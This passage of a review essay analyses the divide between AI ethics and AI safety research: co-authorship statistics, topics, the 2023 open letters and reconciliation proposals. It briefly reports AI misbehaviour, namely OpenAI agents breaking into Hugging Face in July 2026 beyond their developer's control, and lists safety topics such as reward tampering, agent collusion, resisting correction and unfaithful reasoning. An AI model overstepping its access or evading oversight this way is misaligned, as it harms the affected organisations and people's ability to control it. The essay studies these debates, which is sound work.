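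The published percentages imply that Roytburg and Miller put each mixed author on one side or the other, presumably according to which keywords were more common. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. If every link joined two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, then for every 100 links across the divide there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, within a community, which is exactly the published figure. The 83.1% therefore means that about five in six collaborations join people who lean the same way, and many of those people have also used the other community's vocabulary.

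Some of the mixing may be superficial. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper could count as mixed because it describes how its program was tested.

Roytburg and Miller report that homophily was significantly higher than in both null models, but they don't give the chance value. If the two sides are about the same size, it is about 50%. The observed 83% is therefore a substantial preference for one's own side, though a less extreme one than it seems without that baseline. The chance value is lower for links that involve one particular community. Among 100 random links between papers in two equal groups, about 25 would join two safety papers and 50 would join a safety paper to an ethics paper, so a third of the links involving safety papers would stay within safety. In the paper network, 46.5% did, so safety papers were linked to each other more than chance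 would predict, even though more than half of their links led to ethics papers.

The null models also make authors' preference for co-authors with the same label look stronger than it is. Two people who wrote both of their papers together get the same score, whatever the papers are about, so co-authors tend to have matching labels. The null models assign labels to authors at random, which removes this match. A fairer test would shuffle the scores among the papers and then recalculate each author's label. Homophily would probably still exceed chance, but by less.

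### Do a few people hold the communities together?

Two researchers are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they share a co-author, and so on. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs could reach each other within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
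| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The paper emphasises that only 16.9% of cross-community pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But an ethics author was more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. The separation is clearest among people who work closely together, and by seven steps the gap between cross-community pairs and the average for pairs within a community was no longer statistically significant.

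The 21.5% may also be too high a standard. Shuffling labels between two groups of equal size should give the average over all pairs, about 18% from the figures in the table. Perhaps the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have written more papers and so have more connections. If so, part of the shortfall reflects a difference between specialists and generalists.

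The most widely repeated claim is that the connection between the two communities depends on a handful of people. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these paths passed through the best-connected authors.

| Share of routes passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
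| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the routes in the real network and 52.9% in the shuffled ones, a difference that is statistically significant but small. They would carry more than half even if the labels meant nothing, because some people have far more co-authors than others.

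The drop to zero is even less informative. The top 1% is about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors leaves few or none of them, and the same drop occurred in both null models. The zero means only that no routes pass through those authors any more. Other routes may remain, so it doesn't support the claim by the blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, that without the top 1% of bridge authors the communities would be "completely disconnected". Removing 200 authors cut the top 5%'s share by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links, which contradicts Roytburg and Miller's statement that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the null models.

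Homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, which is better evidence that these authors matter. People with many co-authors do cross the divide more than others.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, although the table with that result ranks authors. The version they published in July 2026 has the same wording, but its abstract omits the earlier warning that removing a few authors or papers would dramatically increase segregation.

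### Where the papers appear

Researchers who never write together may still publish in the same places. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller had also studied. Silva defined safety more narrowly than they did, including misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems but not general work on robustness or explanation. With this definition, Silva found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, whereas Roytburg and Miller had found roughly equal numbers. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

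Silva found that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language conferences and 63 at the three ethics conferences. Chance alone would produce a similar split, because the mainstream conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in the study, so these figures aren't evidence that safety researchers avoid the ethics conferences. Safety papers were, if anything, slightly more common at the ethics conferences, where they made up 3.7% of the programme, compared with 3.1% at the others.

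About a third of ethics papers appeared at the ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all papers, so ethics researchers favour their own venues. But 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at mainstream conferences, alongside most of the safety papers. Sharing a conference doesn't by itself show that the two groups read each other's work, since the largest one accepted 5,286 papers in 2025, too many for anyone to read.

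### What each community studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. The March 2026 version of their study covered 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and a later version has five more ethics papers. For ethics, they took everything FAccT and AIES had published since the two conferences began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it, so they started with the papers in their earlier review and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed.

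The researchers listed 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then read each paper's title and abstract, in random order, and assigned the paper up to three categories. The same person repeated this with the two lists combined, so that an ethics paper could receive a safety category and vice versa.

Some risks appeared almost entirely in one community's work. Ethics researchers wrote about people who can't appeal an automated decision, software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and the unequal effects of climate damage. Safety researchers wrote about agents that explore dangerously, tamper with their own rewards, improve themselves or collude with one another, and about models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

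Both communities studied seven other topics, though often with different questions:

| Topic | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can explain | Explanations that are missing or useless to the people affected | Monitoring and controlling a model through its inner workings |
| Misunderstood requirements | Failures of communication between people and systems | Wrong assumptions about a system's purpose or abilities |
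| Unreliable benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Poor performance, misuse, uncontrollable abilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their lives |
| Undisclosed training data | Where the data came from, copyright, abusive content | What models memorise and how well they generalise |
| Changing data | Whether a system stays fair | Whether it keeps working |
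| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, getting round a model's safeguards | Getting round safeguards, poisoned training data |

Two people working on the same topic can take very different approaches. If the robot keeps pressing the patient to take the heart tablet she has refused, an ethics researcher might study what explanation would let her complain effectively. A safety researcher might look inside the model for the pattern that makes it press her, so that engineers could detect it before the robot reached a patient. The two would cite different papers and need different skills, but each might find the other's results useful.

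Among the remedies the two communities propose, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most striking overlap in learning what people value and getting systems to respect it. They found almost no safety papers in which researchers designed a system together with the people it would affect, and few ethics papers that traced the circuits inside a neural network. Silva found a similar difference in methods. Researchers examined the inside of a model in 37.6% of safety papers and 2.2% of ethics papers, and studied people in 1.1% of safety papers and 10.5% of ethics papers. The difference in methods is probably a bigger obstacle to joint work than the difference in topics, because learning to run interviews or analyze the inside of a neural network takes much longer than becoming interested in a new topic.

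Race is the clearest example of a subject discussed almost entirely by one community. Only 8 of Silva's 2,182 safety abstracts mention it. This is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. But even harm caused by safety measures has been treated as an ethics problem, as in several papers that found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English.

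Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared wording over time, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By this measure, safety papers have been becoming more similar to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike. The spread of language models could have a similar effect, because researchers who study the same chatbots will share vocabulary even if they have never heard of each other.

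In the later version, they ran the full papers through a language model, mainly to sort them into four modes of engagement between the fields. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. These figures have no baseline either, and a paper on keeping a robot arm stable may have no reason to mention fairness.

The choice of papers affects all these results. The study defines ethics research as everything published at FAccT and AIES, which leaves out the two-thirds of ethics papers that, by Silva's count, appear at mainstream conferences. Many of those are probably more technical, so the study may exaggerate the difference in methods. It may also exaggerate the overlap in topics, because a safety paper accepted at AIES counts as an ethics paper on a safety topic. Only one person did the coding, so nobody knows how often a second reader would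 have chosen different categories.

The mix of safety papers also reflects the earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 papers in two databases and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383. Of their eight groups, the largest is about noisy data, and the smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes existential risk and agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction. Someone who compares this collection with FAccT is therefore partly comparing fairness research with ordinary work on reliable classifiers.

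### The research nobody counted

The search for the 383 papers covered journals in many disciplines, so it could have picked up safety engineering. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose results applied to only one use, and safety engineers mostly write about particular uses. A safety case for a single hospital robot, for example, would not have qualified. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to reject papers on traditional software engineering.

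The counts also miss much of philosophers' work. "Machine ethics" is one of the ethics keywords, but the search covers only papers from the twelve conferences, and much of the field's work appeared in philosophy journals or before 2020. None of the counts includes the documents that standards committees write, so an engineer could work on IEEE 7000 with philosophers and lawyers for five years without being linked to them in a co-authorship network. The 50 participants in the Hastings workshops would also be linked only if they later wrote papers together.

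The conference counts also miss much AI safety research, because its researchers often publish online. Silva found only 28 conference papers on controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, although these subjects are central to the community's public case.

All three teams sorted papers into ethics, safety or some mixture of the two, apart from those they set aside as neither. These labels let them measure the distance between two communities but not discover a third. An analysis that added safety engineering journals and the membership lists of standards committees, and used a program to find clusters without fixing their number in advance, might show that system safety is further from both communities than they are from each other.

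## The public dispute and the attempts to join the communities

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just begun a year of safety research at OpenAI, told an audience that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Months earlier, he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers the remark exaggerated but not baseless. The hostility became widely known in spring 2023, after two public appeals.

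### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the pause wouldn't affect other AI research or systems already on the market. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, and that the institute then began to verify new ones.

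The first work the letter cited as evidence of AI's risks was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. Its authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who by then worked at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted the priorities of the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. She added that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

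On 31 March Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They welcomed the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, a measure they had proposed in 2021, but rejected most of the rest.

| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Powerful systems that nobody can understand or control | Exploited workers, taken data, synthetic media, concentrated power |
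| Main demand | A six-month pause, then new regulators, audits and liability | Disclosure of training data and model designs, and builders accountable for what their products do |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not tech leaders, nor academics who depend on their money, but the people AI affects most |

The reply's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is overstated, because one of the letter's questions was whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda. The letter did leave out the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies and the artists whose pictures the companies use. The two sides' policies were more alike than their descriptions of the danger. Someone could have supported audits, liability, watermarks and disclosure without deciding whether a "digital mind" was possible.

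On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The statement required nothing of its signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have interrupted their work.

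The signatories didn't divide neatly by community, however. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later studied how to bring AI ethics and AI safety together. None of the four people who wrote the reply signed. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the signed sentence mentioned only extinction.

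### The distraction argument

Critics of the two appeals often argued that talk of extinction was a distraction. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from the harms AI already causes.
3. Governments therefore protect people less well from those harms.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a version of the argument in which talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused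 this, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but the point about ChatGPT is still a good one.

Some critics also suspect that companies spread fear of extinction to avoid regulation of their current products. They may be right about some executives, but Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of futuristic predictions and said that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention. Companies can use either position to argue against rules they dislike, so a position's usefulness to a company is poor evidence that the position is wrong.

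The first premise is true, but it doesn't imply that one subject can gain only if the other loses. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 of them on present harms. If half the articles are now about extinction and the total stays the same, only 50 are about present harms. But if alarm about extinction also doubles the total to 200, 100 are about present harms, more than before. Häggström makes this point in general terms and cites two preliminary studies. One followed several measures of attention and resources through 2023 and found a substantial net gain for AI ethics after the spring's appeals, though the release of GPT-4 in March could account for much of it. In the other, a survey experiment, people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

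The best test of the second premise is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits. All the texts came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

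These were the average changes from reading about existential threats. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
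| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, and did not replicate in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants in every group of the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

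The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But they measured opinions after a single exposure, not after months of news coverage. They also let people give both kinds of harm a high score, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the findings count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also reports a contrary argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms harder to see.

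The evidence on policy is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt mainly with risks from the most capable systems. But President Biden's executive order, issued days earlier, also covered discrimination, privacy and fraud, and most of the EU's high-risk rules concern uses such as sorting job applicants. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them. Nobody knows what these governments would have done without the letters, so the third premise is neither proven nor refuted.

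The article on the Global Digital Compact also argues that wealthy countries' concern with extinction helps to draw investment into a digital economy whose burdens fall on poorer countries, and that the usual list of immediate harms doesn't describe the global South well. Surveys of Americans and Britons can't address this argument. If it is right, moving attention from extinction to "present harms" would not by itself help the people whom both discussions leave out.

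### Does AI ethics ignore severe risks?

AI safety researchers, for their part, complain that their critics dismiss a possible catastrophe without good reason. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, bases this complaint on a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

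Price compares the editors to the NASA officials who overruled engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Price suggests that people should tolerate no more risk from a technology that might kill everyone than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts very roughly at one in ten million. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave outcomes such as extinction a 5% probability if AI reached human level, which is 500,000 times Price's limit.

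One objection is that the 5% is a guess, because there is no record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate it. Price replies that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements, as they did with the Challenger. Another objection is that the rule seems to let anyone forbid anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities experts give for AI aren't tiny.

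He argues persuasively that *Nature* had no grounds for treating the risk as negligible. His rule is less helpful to a funder dividing money between preventing a possible catastrophe and reducing harms that are certainly happening. That decision also depends on what the money would achieve, and it is easier to tell whether an audit has reduced discrimination than whether a proof about future machines has reduced the chance of extinction.

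It is less clear how far the complaint applies to AI ethics. The DAIR reply called the risks hypothetical, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story". Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, says such critics rarely explain where the arguments for existential risk go wrong. Some do, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell), who told *El País* that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Bostrom had offered his orthogonality thesis as a reply to this kind of objection.

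Häggström found that most demands for the other side to step back came from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. He offers psychological explanations, for example that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups have trouble with a risk that would kill everybody equally. He admits that this is speculation, and it doesn't help in judging the arguments any more than the critics' guesses about AI safety researchers' motives do.

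In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company Margaret Mitchell was working for when she criticised the pause letter. The breach was nowhere near extinction, but AI systems had acted outside their developer's control, which made "hypothetical" a less accurate description of some of the risks in dispute. The DAIR authors' principle that accountability lies with a system's builders also applied, since OpenAI was responsible for its agents even though it hadn't intended what they did.

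### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went beyond the letters to ask why people want to build AGI. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements look forward to technology that will greatly improve or replace human beings. Gebru and Torres trace them to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the movements retain eugenicists' ideas about which people are superior, and that AGI is meant to bring about the utopia they envision.

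On this view, AI safety researchers and the people racing to build AGI belong to the same tradition. Torres has argued that even researchers who now want to slow development can't be trusted, because they will join the race once they think alignment is solved.

Häggström calls much of this "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, misleadingly. Hinton had said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than discrimination, and added that discrimination was happening now and people needed to confront it urgently. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the second point. He does concede that the behaviour of the leading laboratories gives Torres some support, since their heads sign statements about extinction while continuing to race to develop AI.

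A movement's history can't show that its claims are false. Norbert Wiener raised the worry that a machine will pursue a badly stated purpose in his work of 1960, and Stuart Russell's version of it doesn't depend on anyone's vision of utopia. The history matters more to who chooses the future that AGI is supposed to bring, since people who imagine a perfected humanity may not have consulted everyone else.

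Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that nobody can adequately test AGI. Engineers can test a system for a defined task, but AGI has no defined task. They recommend building limited systems instead. Dobbe reached much the same conclusion from system safety, and AI safety researchers who doubt that anyone can test a superintelligence could accept most of the premises. The acronym got more attention, but this part of the article seems more useful for relations between the communities.

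Häggström suggests that AI safety researchers, his own side, make a concession. They often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which invites the charge of longtermism, but they could argue instead that people alive today are in danger. He sees AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI with little interference. But in a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell argued alongside LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, against Bengio and Max Tegmark.

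### Proposals for reconciliation

People tried to reconcile the two communities well before the letters. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, described AI experts as divided into "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the division between those who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who want it to benefit society was more important. Most people in AI ethics and AI safety would be in the second group and could campaign together for research norms and policies that improve AI of every kind.

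The following year Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, argued that near-term and long-term concerns are connected. Price quotes their observation that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones. For example, if legislators decide today that a care robot's maker isn't liable when the robot pressures patients, it may be hard to hold the makers of its more capable successors liable.

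In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: whether an issue concerns present or future technology, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. The home-care robot shows why separating them helps. A robot that wears down one patient's resistance uses present technology and harms her now. If millions of people slowly got used to obeying such machines, the technology would be the same, but the effects would come later and be less certain and far larger. Kasirzadeh has since argued that existential risk could come from many smaller harms that accumulate until a society can no longer recover from a shock, so work on today's harms could also help prevent extinction.

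Separating the dimensions clears up misunderstandings, but people who understand each other may still want different things. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas therefore proposed in 2021 that the communities look for an "incompletely theorised agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. For example, a law could require the robot's maker to report every case in which the robot kept pressing a patient after she had refused. An ethics researcher could support the law because it helps patients complain, and a safety researcher could support it because it provides early evidence of machines that override people's objections.

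This works only where the two sets of reasons lead to the same policy. A rule allowing only a few licensed companies to train the most powerful models might appeal to someone who fears a race to build them, but someone who fears concentrated power would have good reason to oppose it.

Bristow and colleagues focus more on how people behave. They think describing the field as two opposed camps is harmful because it pressures people with mixed views to choose one. They recommend that organisations assign different concerns to different teams, bring in people from many backgrounds, and let the public contribute to decisions where appropriate. They also want researchers to test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did, and to say openly when they agree with the other side. The DAIR authors expressed such agreement when they endorsed watermarking, but only in half a sentence before accusing the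 other side of "fearmongering".

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. They argued that technical work on alignment isn't enough, because safety also depends on the institutions around a system, and no group of experts should decide alone which harms count. For example, if a robot's maker sets a target for how many doses a patient takes, aligning the robot perfectly with that target would only make it better at pressuring the patient. AI safety researchers would have to do more under this proposal than in a joint campaign, because they would have to share control of their research agenda.

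Harding and Kirk-Giannini would define AI safety more broadly. On what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. They argue that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice apply a narrower concept that treats bias and privacy as marginal. They conclude that work on these social harms is AI safety research, and that the people who do it should take part whenever politicians discuss AI safety. They think the boundary matters because it affects who reads whose work and whom governments consult as experts.

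They also oppose treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so they disagree with some of the engineers who want AI researchers to learn from older fields. But those engineers study hospitals and managers as well as machines, so their work would easily fit the broad definition.

Some researchers may not welcome a definition broad enough to include them. AI ethics researchers also study who benefits from a system and who had a say in it, and someone can suffer an injustice without an obvious harm. They might also wonder whether the larger, better-known field would absorb theirs without changing its own priorities. Governments could formally adopt the definition and still invite the same experts.

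Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the communities deal with their differences:

- In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. Much of the argument about TESCREAL fits this description.
- In disengagement, people avoid the subject, for example by saying that they just do technical work.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a conference or divide up the topics without discussing how these interact. The Hastings participants came close to this when they left bias to AI Now.
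- In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and look for work they can do together, such as attacking a system jointly to find its faults.

Confrontation can reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think its cruder forms drive away newcomers and people with mixed views. They favour bridging, and distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems. They chose problems, partly because bridging communities or worldviews would need sociological or anthropological research, and they expect shared problems to bring people together later. Starting with problems is sensible because two researchers can improve a benchmark without agreeing about extinction risk. In their own comparison, however, the communities used very different methods to study the same topics, so researchers who share a problem may still not work together.

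### Institutions for both

A workshop on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford took up the approach Lazar and Nelson had recommended. The Hastings workshops had introduced people to each other without producing a joint research programme, so the Stanford workshop's success depends on whether its participants went on to work together.

The International AI Safety Report has more influence because governments commissioned it. Its chair, Bengio, signed both of the 2023 appeals. The first edition covered bias and privacy as well as loss of control, and so applied something close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. But it gave each risk its own section, which is closer to coexistence than to bridging. The second edition, published in February 2026, focused on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left less room for the older concerns of AI ethics.

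The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell helped to found, includes both fields in its name. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it among existing efforts to bridge the two communities. An association that meets every year can give researchers a lasting reason to know each other's work, which workshops and reports can't. IASEAI is too new to have had much effect on the measurements of co-authorship, which end in 2025. If it is working, similar measurements should later show its members writing more papers across the divide than comparable researchers who never joined.

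### From "safety" to "security"

While researchers argued over what "safety" should include, two governments removed the word from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it also dropped bias from the institute's work. This does not clearly confirm the argument that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, because the government shifted the focus to crime and national security and didn't say that extinction was more urgent than bias. Ministers also had other reasons for the change, since they wanted faster growth and good relations with Washington.

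The AI ethics community lost more than the AI safety community. People who study dangerous capabilities could continue at the British institute under a new name, while AI ethics researchers lost even a nominal place there. That could have made ethics researchers more resentful, or persuaded both communities that governments wanting less regulation were a common opponent. There is little direct evidence that researchers reacted in either way.

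### Who signed the later appeals

Later public appeals show some effort to combine the two sets of concerns. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, published a letter on "present harms and emerging threats" with three proposals for US policy. In autumn 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The condition of public support, which was not in the pause letter, is close to the DAIR authors' demand that the people AI affects should have a say.

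The call had more than 134,000 signatures by 2026, and its supporters ranged from Hinton and Bengio to the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. The coalition was much wider than in 2023, but most signatories belonged to neither research community, so the total is weak evidence of whether AI ethics researchers had changed their minds.

The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 uses still more of the language of AI ethics. It objects to replacing people and to concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions", and calls for AI that protects dignity and strengthens communities. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had complained in 2023 that the pause letter ignored concentrated power. The institute describes the declaration's supporters as a broad coalition, but adopting the AI ethics community's concerns does not show that the institute has won its trust. Signatures from people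 who had opposed the pause letter would be better evidence of reconciliation.
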